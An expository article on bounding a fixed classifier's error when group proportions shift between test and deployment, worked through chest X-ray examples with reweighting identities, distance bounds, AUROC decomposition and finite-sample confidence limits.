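# Bounding classifier error when the mix of known groups changes

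## What changes when a classifier meets a different mix of groups?

A classifier is a rule, almost always a computer program, that assigns a case to one of a few categories based on a description of the case. One example is a program that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal". The X-ray is the input, the correct category is the label, and the error rate is the share of cases in which the program's output differs from the label. In what follows, the classifier is fixed, meaning that nobody retrains or adjusts it between the test and its use.

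Developers measure a classifier's error rate on source data, which are cases with known labels. The classifier is then used on deployment data, whose labels are not yet known. The two seldom have the same mix of groups. Suppose a classifier that reads X-rays errs on 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older patients. In source data with four younger patients for every older one, its overall error rate is 8%. In a clinic where 60% of patients are in the older group, it is 14%, even though the error rate within each group is unchanged. Hsu (2023) explains in the lecture note *Balanced error rate* that a test error rate estimates the error under the distribution the test cases came from, and that any statement about another distribution needs a further assumption.

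### Why the labels come late or never

In medicine, measuring the error again in deployment is often impractical. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, say that true labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

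Late labels can keep an alarm from detecting a classifier's decline. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct, drops by more than 5% from its starting level. When labels were available instantly, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulated period.

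Some labels never become available. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that in the United Kingdom, when software reports "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals lose the discrepancy audits that used to expose mistakes. As a substitute, it suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the software passed. Labels are also lost when a program warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors step in, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. *Validation is not enough* (2026) lists the influence of the system's own use, along with delay and incompleteness, among the common defects of clinical outcome labels. Doctors could leave some patients untreated for comparison, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that ethics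 and regulation can rule this out. The same review describes a system that uses a language model to extract substitute labels from radiology reports, which helps, though these labels can also be wrong.

A hospital usually knows right away how old its patients are, which site they came to and which machine took the picture. It can use this information to learn something about the classifier's error, provided that a condition described in the rest of this section holds.

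### Groups and their proportions

Groups are recorded categories that divide up the cases so that every case belongs to exactly one group. For example, combining two age bands with three hospitals gives six groups, one of which is patients under 60 at the first hospital. The group proportion is the share of cases that belong to group g, written p_g in the source data and q_g in deployment. Each set of proportions adds up to one. The group-wise error e_g is the fraction of group g's source cases that the classifier gets wrong.

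The mix of groups can change for ordinary reasons. The number of Americans aged 85 and over rose from 4.3 million in 2000 to 6.3 million in 2020 (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*), so a classifier tested on old records will be used on more very old patients than its test data contained. A hospital chain may test a program mostly on records from its city teaching hospital and then use it in its rural clinics. A hospital that buys more portable X-ray machines will produce a larger share of bedside films, even if the films from each type of machine look the same as before.

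Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Change is Hard* that the choice of groups can lead to vastly different problems. Defining groups by the label alone makes the problem one of class imbalance, while defining them by a demographic attribute makes it one of fairness. Much of the machine-learning literature defines groups by an attribute and the label together, for instance "waterbird photographed on land". Such groups are awkward for evaluation without labels, because nobody can count them in unlabelled deployment data. Age bands, hospitals and device types can be counted without labels.

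Now write P_g(x, y) for the distribution of inputs x and labels y within group g. It gives the chance of each combination of X-ray and correct answer when one picks a case from the group at random. The source data follow the mixture

P_source(x, y) = Σ_g p_g P_g(x, y)

and the deployment data follow the mixture

P_deploy(x, y) = Σ_g q_g P_g(x, y).

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups in a population, while the distribution of cases within each group stays the same. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use this definition in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They simulate a large shift in which two groups each make up 45% of the training cases and two others each make up 5%, but all four each make up 25% of the test cases.

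### The central assumption

Everything rests on one condition, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, state in essentially this form:

P_source(x, y | g) = P_deploy(x, y | g) for every group g.

The condition is that the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each group is the same in deployment as in the source data. The paper's example is a risk model built on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the cases, and meant for a region where it makes up 30%. The condition allows this increase, but it is violated if the minority patients in the region are sicker than those at the medical centres or have different-looking records.

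If the condition holds, any fixed classifier has the same error rate within each group as before, and its overall error in deployment is the sum of q_g e_g over the groups. The condition is stronger than this formula requires. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, assume only that the classifier's performance within each group stays the same. That could happen by luck if a group's films became harder in one respect and easier in another, but the luck would be specific to one classifier. The condition on the joint distribution keeps the error rates within groups unchanged for every classifier, and one can argue for or against it from knowledge of the patients and the machines.

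Even when nothing changes within each group, the relationship between inputs and labels can change in the whole population. Suppose that among patients with a certain faint shadow on an X-ray, 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones have the disease. If half the patients with the shadow are older, 12.5% of all patients with the shadow have the disease. If four in five are older, 17% do. Subpopulation shift therefore differs from covariate shift, which Dolin and colleagues define as a change in the inputs while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Label shift is the special case of subpopulation shift in which the groups are the labels themselves, so the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution.

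Within-group shift breaks the condition, and the recorded proportions may not show it. For example, 34% of Americans over 85 were 90 or older in 2000, and 40% were by 2020 (Katanoda and colleagues). A hospital that records "85 and over" as a single group would therefore have older patients in that group in 2020 than in 2000. Finer age bands would turn this change back into a change of proportions, if the patients' ages had been recorded.

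A group may also be missing from the source data, so that p_g is zero and q_g is above zero. Yang and colleagues use the term "attribute generalization" for the task of handling such groups. For example, the hospital may have bought a new scanner model after the test. No source case came from that scanner, so there is no group-wise error to carry over, and without further assumptions the error on its images could be anything up to 100%.

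One branch of theory uses the term "subpopulation shift" differently. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides both populations into components and matches each source component with one in deployment. Matched components must share a true class, but their inputs need not follow the same distribution or even overlap. For example, the paper pairs poodles eating dog food with Labradors eating meat, both under the class "dog". A classifier that errs on 2% of the poodles might err on most of the Labradors, so its error rate on a source component may not hold for the matching one. The theory's guarantees therefore don't help estimate the error of an existing classifier. They apply to a newly trained one, whose predictions must stay the same when unlabelled images are slightly altered. If the matched components are close enough together, correct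 labels then spread from one to the other.

### Estimates and bounds

An estimate is a best figure that may be too high or too low, while a bound is a limit that the true value does not pass, either for certain or with a stated probability. Suppose the classifier gets all of sixty randomly chosen test cases from one group right. The estimate of its error in that group is zero, which is probably too low. These sixty cases alone can't give a useful bound that holds for certain, because any true error rate short of 100% could produce sixty correct answers. But if the true rate were 5% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the sixtieth power is about 0.046). So 5% is an upper confidence bound at the 95% level. The 95% describes the procedure. If somebody repeated the test on fresh samples and recomputed the bound each time, the bound would fall below the true rate at most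 one time in twenty in the long run.

Bounds that hold with certainty become informative when their inputs are exact. Kulynych and Asoodeh give an example with three groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the validation population and 40%, 20% and 40% of the deployment population. The classifier's performance within each group is unknown but does not change. If its overall score is 0.5 in validation, its score in deployment must lie between about 0.29 and 0.71. These limits are certain because they account for every set of group scores compatible with the overall score. When the inputs are computed from a sample, the guarantee instead holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a failure probability that the user chooses.

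Both kinds of guarantee assume that only the mix of groups changes, not the patients within each group. The 5% failure probability of a 95% bound covers only the chance of an unlucky sample, so the bound may not hold if the patients within a group have changed.

### From death rates to group-robust learning

The underlying idea is much older than machine learning. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London comparing the health of districts by the average age at death. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, recount that the actuary Neison replied within a month that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, and calculated what each district's figure would have been with the age structure of the metropolis. The Registrar-General's report for England and Wales began to standardise death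 rates routinely in 1883. Standardisation multiplies the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population and adds up the results. The same calculation gives a classifier's overall error rate when mistakes replace deaths.

Epidemiologists standardise for a slightly different purpose, to compare populations, and their standard population can be artificial. For a classifier, the result forecasts error on a real deployment population, so a mistake in the group shares or group error rates directly affects the forecast.

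The nineteenth-century work also showed that the choice of groups matters, because dividing people by age alone could be too coarse. The Danish statistician Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. He expected 301 based on age-specific death rates for the whole country, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, he expected 392, which made the doctors look rather healthy.

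Machine learning researchers used the idea to model how data sets come to differ. In 2006, Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* described a "latent prior probability change", in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs is fixed given some hidden variable and only the frequencies of that variable change. In a 2009 chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Storkey called this "source component shift" and suggested that it may be the most common form of shift. One of the chapter's examples is a product that comes from several factories, in proportions that depend on the retailer's supply chain. In the version of this model closest to the present one, the source of each case is unknown and has to be inferred, which is unnecessary when the groups are recorded.

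Group-robust learning, the most recent strand, trains classifiers to do well on every known group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adopted a setting from two earlier papers, by Hu and colleagues and by Oren and colleagues, and trained neural networks to perform well on the least favourable mixture of the groups. On a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, a conventionally trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. Asiaee and Aryan recommend this worst-case approach when the deployment proportions are uncertain. When a census or a policy fixes those proportions, Asiaee and Aryan target the average error at those proportions instead.

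## How do group-wise error rates determine the error in deployment?

Draw one case at random from the deployment data. It comes from group g with probability q_g. If it does, the classifier gets it wrong with probability e_g, because cases within the group follow the same distribution as in the source data. Adding up these chances over all groups gives the overall error:

deployment error = Σ_g q_g e_g.

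The right-hand side is the reweighted error. Replacing q_g with p_g in the same sum gives the error on the source data. Asiaee and Aryan write the identity for two groups and for any penalty between 0 and 1. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the average penalty is the error rate. The identity is exact for the true group-wise error rates, but rates estimated from a test sample have a margin of error that carries over to the result.

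### A worked example with two age bands

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a neural network to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a public collection with unusually rich records about each patient and film. They tested the network on 22,281 images not used in training, and broke the results down by recorded attributes and by groups that a clustering algorithm had found.

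The table below shows some of the rows for recorded attributes, with accuracy converted to error. Sensitivity is the share of images with an enlarged heart that the network flags. Specificity is the share of images without one that it leaves unflagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random image with an enlarged heart gets a higher score than a random image without one.

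| Group | Images | Error | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to age 60 | 10,032 | 9% | 51% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 16% | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |
| White | 12,635 | 13% | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| Black | 1,164 | 17% | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |
| Asian | 2,418 | 14% | 48% | 93% | 0.86 |
| All images | 22,281 | 13% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |

The two age bands cover all but 20 of the images. The younger band makes up 45.1% of them and the older band 54.9%, so the source error is 0.451 × 9% + 0.549 × 16%, or about 12.8%. If a hospital uses the network on a set of images in which 80% come from patients over 60, the error there is 0.20 × 9% + 0.80 × 16% = 14.6%.

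Bissoto and colleagues give accuracies to the nearest percentage point, so each group's error could be up to half a point higher or lower than the table shows. Because the weights add up to one, rounding can move the 14.6% by at most half a point.

The group proportions must be measured in the same unit as the error rates, in this case images. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a CheXpert sample of 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients, about three each. If older patients have more X-rays each than younger ones, a hospital where 80% of the patients are over 60 will get more than 80% of its images from that group, and a forecast based on patient numbers will be too low.

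The rows for race cover only White, Black and Asian patients, who account for 16,217 images, a little under three quarters of the test set. A forecast for a whole hospital would need another row for everyone else. Rows for different attributes, such as race and age, can't go into the same sum, because an image of a 70-year-old White patient would count twice.

### How far the error can move

A hospital may know roughly how much its mix will change without knowing every proportion. Kim and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. Subtracting the source error from the deployment error gives

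deployment error − source error = Σ_g (q_g − p_g) e_g.

Some groups gain share and others lose it. Since both sets of proportions add up to one, the total gain equals the total loss, and each equals the total variation distance

D = ½ Σ_g |q_g − p_g|.

In other words, D is the smallest fraction of cases that would have to switch groups to turn the source mix into the deployment mix. Let e₊ be the average error of the groups that gain share, weighting each by the size of its gain, and let e₋ be the corresponding average for the groups that lose share. The change in error is then D × (e₊ − e₋). Both averages lie between the smallest group-wise error, e_min, and the largest, e_max, so their difference can't exceed the gap between those two. Therefore

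|deployment error − source error| ≤ D × (e_max − e_min).

The proof also shows how much of this allowance a given shift uses. Kim and colleagues define an alignment factor

A = (e₊ − e₋) / (e_max − e_min),

which lies between −1 and 1, and the exact change in error is D × (e_max − e_min) × A. A positive factor means that cases have moved towards groups with higher error, and a negative one means the opposite. If all groups have the same error, the change is zero and the factor can be set to zero.

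With two groups, one group's share grows by exactly as much as the other's shrinks. The average e₊ is the error of the growing group and e₋ is the error of the shrinking group, so the factor is 1 or −1 and the bound is exact. In the example, the share of images from patients over 60 rises from 54.9% to 80%, so D is about 0.251. The error rates of the two age bands differ by 7 percentage points, and 0.251 × 7 is about 1.8. Adding this to the source error of just over 12.8% gives 14.6% again. If the older band's share had shrunk by the same amount, the error would have fallen to about 11.1%.

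The bound can be loose when there are three or more groups. The White, Black and Asian patients in the table make up 77.9%, 7.2% and 14.9% of their combined images. If the White share falls by 20 points, the distance is 0.20. The gap is 4 points, so the combined error of 13.4% can change by at most 0.8 points. It rises by the full 0.8 points if the Black share grows by 20 points, because cases move from the group with the lowest error to the one with the highest. If the Asian share grows by 20 points instead, the error rises by only 0.2 points and the alignment factor is 0.25.

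If the hospital knows all the proportions, it doesn't need the bound, because the identity gives the exact error from the same group error rates. The bound is useful when the hospital knows only a limit on the change, for instance that no more than a tenth of the images will move between age bands. The error will then stay within 0.7 points of its source value. One very small group with a very high error can make the bound much looser, because it sets e_max even if its share hardly changes.

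### Where the gap between groups comes from

The same shift raises a classifier's error more when the error rates of its groups are further apart. In the X-ray example, disease rates alone explain about half of the 7-point gap between the age bands. If π_g is the disease rate in group g, s_g the sensitivity and t_g the specificity, the accuracy in the group is π_g s_g + (1 − π_g) t_g. Solving this for π_g with the numbers in the table gives a disease rate of about 9% in the younger band and 17% in the older one. The network misses more than half of the enlarged hearts but seldom raises a false alarm, so its error increases with the disease rate. If it had its overall sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 94% in both bands, it would misclassify about 10% of the younger band's images and 14% of the older band's.

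Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that we should expect such gaps. Even a model that does as well as possible in every group will generally do better in some than in others, because patients differ between groups. Better training therefore can't always close the gap, though poor training data can widen it.

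Kim and colleagues study this widening in a simple setting with two groups, where an incidental feature of the input always agrees with the label in the first group and always contradicts it in the second. When the first group dominates the training data, a classifier can lower its average loss by relying on this feature. They prove that as the first group's share grows from one half towards one, the second group's loss minus the first group's never decreases. In their simulated shift from a lopsided training mix to four equal groups, a distance of 0.40, a model for tabular data classified about 66% of cases correctly on average over the groups but only about 31% in the worst one. Lopsided data can thus increase both factors in the bound, since the source data often come from the same collection as the training data.

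### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A program that called every heart normal would misclassify about 9% of images in the younger band and 17% in the older band, almost the same error rates as the trained network's, and it would never find an enlarged heart. Hospitals therefore also want forecasts of other measures. Whether a measure can be reweighted in the same way as the error depends on what it averages over.

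Pfohl and colleagues call a measure decomposable if it is the mean of a value computed for each case. The error rate is decomposable, and so is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For any such measure, the deployment value is the sum over groups of q_g times the value in group g, and the distance bound holds when the gap in that measure replaces the gap in error rate.

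Sensitivity is also an average, but only over positive cases, which here are the images with an enlarged heart. Each group must therefore count according to its share of the positive cases, which is proportional to q_g π_g:

deployment sensitivity = Σ_g q_g π_g s_g / Σ_g q_g π_g.

Specificity follows the same rule, with 1 − π_g in place of π_g and t_g in place of s_g. Neither forecast requires labels from deployment, because each group keeps its disease rate under subpopulation shift and the developer can take that rate from the source data.

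The rows for White and Black patients show that one shift can affect two measures very differently. Solving for the disease rates as before gives about 14% for White patients and 21% for Black patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest X-ray classifiers, reports somewhat lower rates of 11.5% and 18.3% in the CheXpert data.

If we exclude the other patients, Black patients supply 8.4% of the source images. If they supplied half of the images in deployment, the error would rise from 13.3% to 15.0%. Their share of the positive cases would rise from 12% to 60%, and the sensitivity would rise from 45% to 53%. Using the disease rates from *From Detection to Mitigation* changes both sensitivities by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

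The error and the sensitivity rise together because the network flags images of Black patients more readily. Per 100 images, it raises about 8.7 false alarms for Black patients and 5.2 for White patients. Because enlarged hearts are more common among the Black patients, the network also misses slightly more of them per 100 images, 8.3 against 7.8, even though it finds a larger fraction. The network performs exactly as before within each group, but a hospital would conclude that it had become worse if it tracked only the error, or better if it tracked only the sensitivity.

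The distance bound also works for sensitivity if the distance is computed from each group's share of the positive cases before and after the mix changes. In the example, this distance is about 0.48, and multiplying it by the 17-point gap in sensitivity gives 8.1 points, the full rise. The distance computed from the groups' shares of all cases is 0.42, which would give a limit of 7.1 points, less than the true change.

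Cut-offs can lead to a similar mistake. Glocker and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that it raised a false alarm on 20% of the negative images in the whole sample. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the rate stays at 20% only if the group mix stays the same. In the example with White and Black patients, the false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off rises from 6.4% to 8.4% as the mix changes.

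Precision, the share of flagged images that really show an enlarged heart, takes one more step. If f_g is the fraction of group g's images that the network flags, then

deployment precision = Σ_g q_g π_g s_g / Σ_g q_g f_g.

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both averages over all cases, so we reweight each and then divide. Averaging the groups' precisions with the weights q_g gives a wrong answer, because a group in which the network flags almost nothing would count as much as an equally large group with many flags. A hospital can measure the denominator directly in deployment, since counting flagged images requires no labels.

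In the example, precision rises from about 54% to 57% with the disease rates calculated from the table, and from about 49% to 53% with those from *From Detection to Mitigation*. It rises in both cases, but its level depends much more on the disease rates than the level of sensitivity did.

A developer who has the individual test cases can avoid separate formulas by weighting each source case from group g by q_g/p_g and computing every measure on the weighted data. Randomly sampling cases from each group to match the deployment proportions also works. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test set in a related way, but they also equalized disease rates across groups. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it would distort a forecast for a hospital, where the groups' disease rates still differ.

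### Why AUROC needs comparisons between groups

Many medical studies report AUROC because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is an average over pairs, each made up of one positive and one negative case, and the two cases in a pair can come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split it up accordingly. Let u_g be group g's share of the positive cases, v_h group h's share of the negative cases, and a_gh the chance that a positive case from g scores above a negative case from h. Then

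AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h u_g v_h a_gh.

With four groups, this takes sixteen values of a_gh, and a table like the one above contains only four of them, the within-group AUROCs. The other twelve are easy to compute from individual scores by counting how many pairs are in the right order, but a reader who has only the published table can't recover them.

The values between groups can differ a lot from those within groups. Using COMPAS, a US criminal justice data set, Kallus and Zhou trained a score to rank people who did not reoffend above people who went on to commit a violent crime. It ordered 73.7% of pairs correctly among Black people and 70.1% among White people. It was right in only 60.4% of pairs where the person who did not reoffend was Black and the violent reoffender was White, but in 81.3% of pairs where the races were reversed. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level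 Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, use a similar split to find a model's faults. A low value within a group means that the model fails to separate positive from negative cases there, while a low value between groups means that it misranks cases from different groups against each other.

With an equal mix of White and Black patients in the X-ray example, about half of all pairs would combine patients from both groups. The table doesn't give an AUROC for these pairs, but we can bound it because all the sensitivities and specificities in the table use the same cut-off. A pair is certainly in the right order if the positive case scores above the cut-off and the negative case scores below it. For a positive case from a Black patient and a negative case from a White patient, the chance of this is 0.60 × 0.94, or 56%. The pair is certainly in the wrong order if the positions are reversed,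 and the chance of that is 0.40 × 0.06, or 2.4%. Doing the same for the other kind of mixed pair puts the AUROC in deployment between 0.67 and 0.91, a wide range given that the two within-group AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.86.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct an extreme case. Half of every group is positive, and within each group all positive cases score above all negative ones, so every within-group AUROC is 1. But the groups are also ranked, with every case in one group scoring above every case in the groups before it. A positive and a negative case from different groups are therefore in the right order only half the time, and the overall AUROC is ½ + ½ Σ_g q_g², where q_g is group g's share of the population. For three groups of equal size this is about 0.67. The lowest within-group AUROC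 is therefore not a lower bound on the overall AUROC, whereas the overall error can never exceed the worst group's error. Group-wise error rates would reveal the problem in this example, because any single cut-off misclassifies half the cases in at least two of the three groups.

If one classifier has a lower error than another in every group, the identity makes it the better one at every mix. But a classifier with a higher AUROC in every group can still have a lower AUROC at some mixes. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 of its answers from four question-answering tasks. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks wrong answers above right ones. In 239 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, but in 66 of these pairs the other had the higher AUROC at some mix of the tasks.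 These reversals occurred because scores ran higher on some tasks than on others. All 66 disappeared after the researchers converted each method's scores to ranks within each task.

The reversals also depended on how the researchers marked the answers. Of the 62 they found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three marking schemes. The researchers also compared confidence scores for a single image classifier on distorted photographs. When they grouped the photographs into four families of distortion, one score was ahead in every family in 15 comparisons, and it stayed ahead at every mix in all 15. When they grouped the photographs by 15 types of distortion instead, one score was ahead in every group in 14 comparisons. That score stayed ahead at every mix in ten of these and fell behind by at least 0.05 at some mix in one, and the method was inconclusive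 for the other three.

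## How is the bound computed from finite samples?

The 14.6% forecast in the X-ray example does not account for sampling error in the three measured numbers used to compute it: the 9% and 16% error rates of the two age bands, and the 80% share of images from patients over 60. An upper confidence bound on the deployment error is the largest reweighted error possible when each of these numbers stays within a limit that its true value is unlikely to pass.

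Suppose the hospital picks 1,000 of its unlabelled images at random and finds that 800 come from patients over 60. The labelled source data contain 10,032 images from the younger band and 12,229 from the older one.

### The joint bound, step by step

The calculation starts with an upper limit on the error in each group. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If a classifier gets a fraction ê of n independent cases wrong, then the limit

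ê + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

falls below the true error rate with probability at most δ, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is true for every sample size and every true error rate.

The next step is to compute a confidence region for the deployment proportions, a set of mixes that contains the true mix with a stated probability. With two groups, the older band's share determines the whole mix, so the hospital can bound that share with the same inequality, where n is now the number of deployment images. It needs only an upper limit, because the older band has the higher error. It can choose between an upper and a lower limit after seeing the labelled data, because the deployment sample is independent of those data.

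Each of the three limits can fail. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. For a joint confidence of 95%, the hospital can therefore give each limit a failure probability of 5%/3, or 1 in 60. The margin is then 1.4 points for the younger band's error, 1.3 points for the older band's error and 4.5 points for the older band's share. The largest reweighted error within these limits is

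0.155 × 10.4% + 0.845 × 17.3% = 16.2%.

Most of the 1.6 points between the estimate and the bound come from the labelled images of older patients. Their margin of 1.3 points applies to 80% of the mix, so it adds about 1.0 point. The younger band's labelled images add 0.3 points. The deployment sample is by far the smallest of the three, but it also adds only 0.3 points. It adds so little because moving 4.5% of the images between the bands has a small effect when the bands' error limits differ by only about 7 points. If the hospital knew its mix exactly, the bound would fall to about 15.9%. With 100 deployment images instead of 1,000, the uncertainty about the mix would add about 1 point.

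The hospital can split the failure probability unequally, as long as it fixes the split in advance. But giving four fifths of the probability to the older band's error limit would lower the bound by just 0.05 points. Adding more limits widens the margins slowly, because the number of limits enters only through the square root of a logarithm. A hundred limits instead of three would make each margin about 36% wider at the same sample sizes. Finer groups reduce precision mainly because they leave fewer labelled cases in each group.

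With more than two groups, each share needs a lower and an upper limit. In the worst mix, every group starts at its lower limit, and the remaining share goes first to the group with the highest error limit, then to the next highest, without exceeding any group's upper limit. For example, suppose three groups have error limits of 10%, 15% and 30%, observed shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a margin of 5 points on each share. The worst mix is 45%, 30% and 25%, which gives a bound of 16.5%, compared with 15.5% at the observed shares.

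Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, combine Hoeffding limits, a union bound and a maximisation in the same way for a related problem. Their groups are combinations of a sensitive attribute and a label. They assume that the deployment mix lies within a chosen distance of the source mix, so they need intervals for the source proportions, whereas the hospital needs them for the deployment proportions. With S attribute values and C classes, they use 2SC intervals that each fail with probability at most δ, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2SCδ. For two attribute values, two classes and a δ of 1%, this is 92%. However, they describe their sample as the training data, and Hoeffding's inequality needs cases that were not used in training, because a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on the cases it learned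 from.

The cases must also be a random sample of their group. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show what can happen otherwise, using conversations in which people rated language models' responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. A hospital that labels mainly the films doctors have complained about would face the same problem.

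### Exact limits and small samples

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the observed error rate. It is wide enough for a true rate of 50%, where samples vary most, so it is wider than necessary for a classifier that errs on 9% or 16% of cases. A Clopper–Pearson limit instead uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of mistakes in n independent cases. The upper limit is the error rate at which the probability of making no more mistakes than were observed is δ. The earlier limit of 5% for sixty correct answers out of sixty is a Clopper–Pearson limit, rounded up slightly.

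In the X-ray example, Clopper–Pearson limits with the same failure probabilities are 9.6% and 16.7% for the two error rates and 82.6% for the older band's share. The joint bound is then about 15.5%, which cuts the margin from 1.6 points to 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for a penalty that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the squared error used in the Brier score, because Clopper–Pearson limits rely on the binomial distribution, which applies only to counts of mistakes.

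The choice of method matters most in small groups. Each upper limit in the table has a nominal 1 in 60 chance of falling below the true rate. A Wald limit assumes that sample results follow a normal distribution and adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. A Wilson limit makes the same assumption but computes the standard error at the limit instead of at the observed rate.

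| Method | 0 errors in 50 cases | 8 errors in 50 | 1,957 errors in 12,229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Wilson | 8.3% | 29.8% | 16.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.9% | 30.3% | 16.7% |
| Hoeffding | 20.2% | 36.2% | 17.3% |

When a classifier makes no errors on fifty cases, the Wald upper limit on its error rate is 0%, which would mean that fifty correct answers prove it perfect. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using Wilson intervals, because some of its clinical groups had 60 or fewer cases and few or no errors. Wilson intervals are close to the exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, but their true confidence can fall somewhat below the stated level, while Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least that level.

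Normal approximations for other measures also need a fair number of cases. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated tests for differences in AUROC in subgroups of 25 to 800 cases. In small subgroups, the tests detected differences more often than theory predicted, and the simulated and theoretical detection rates became close only at about 200 cases.

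With 50 labelled cases, the Hoeffding margin is 20 points. If the older band had only 50 labelled images and the network got 8 of them wrong, the estimate for the hospital would still be 14.6%, but the joint bound would be 32% with Hoeffding's inequality or 27% with Clopper–Pearson limits. To reduce this group's margin to 5 points, the hospital would need about 820 labelled images with Hoeffding's inequality or about 300 with Clopper–Pearson.

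A small sample can also change which mix is the worst. Suppose the younger band is the one with 50 labelled images, and the network gets 5 wrong. The younger band's estimated error is then 10%, compared with 16% for the older band. But because the sample is small, its upper limit is 30%, which exceeds the older band's 17%. The worst mix now has the smallest share of older patients consistent with the data, about 75%, and the bound is 20.5%. The hospital therefore needs a lower limit on the older share, even though older patients have the higher estimated error.

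The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) automates much of this work. It uses Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and other ratios. For AUROC, it uses DeLong's method, a standard formula, by default. It switches to Newcombe's formula in groups of 50 or fewer cases and in groups where the scores separate positive and negative cases perfectly, because DeLong's intervals are unreliable there.

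For measures without a formula, the toolbox offers the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. If a measure needs both positive and negative cases, the toolbox can resample them separately so that even a small group has both in every resample. Like the Wald limit, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty when the sample contains no errors, because every resample of fifty correct answers is also all correct.

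Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets users exclude groups below a minimum size. It also tests whether each group differs from the cases that share none of its defining attributes, for example women under 25 against everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25. The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes these tests stricter as their number grows, which guards against singling out a group whose estimate is worst only by chance. The correction applies to the tests and not to the toolbox's intervals, so a user who combines those intervals into a joint bound still has to split the failure probability among them.

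### Counting groups in deployment

If the hospital records every patient's age, it can count the groups directly. If some ages are missing, it can assign those patients' images to the group with the higher error limit, which keeps the bound valid. If 3% of the images lack an age, this raises the bound by at most about 0.2 points.

The hospital may also want a forecast for one batch of 1,000 images. If it knows the age for each image, it knows the older band's share of the batch exactly, so that share needs no margin. The number of mistakes would still vary by chance, even if the error rates were exactly 9% and 16%. It would average 146, with a standard deviation of about 11. The bound of 16.2% applies to the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a single batch may exceed it.

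Deployment records sometimes omit the group, for instance when a hospital removes ages before sharing images. A second classifier, trained on source images with known ages, can predict each image's group. Counting these predictions gives the wrong share for each group, because the counts are biased towards the proportions in the classifier's training data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) explains this bias and describes a correction whose two-group version dates back to at least 1966.

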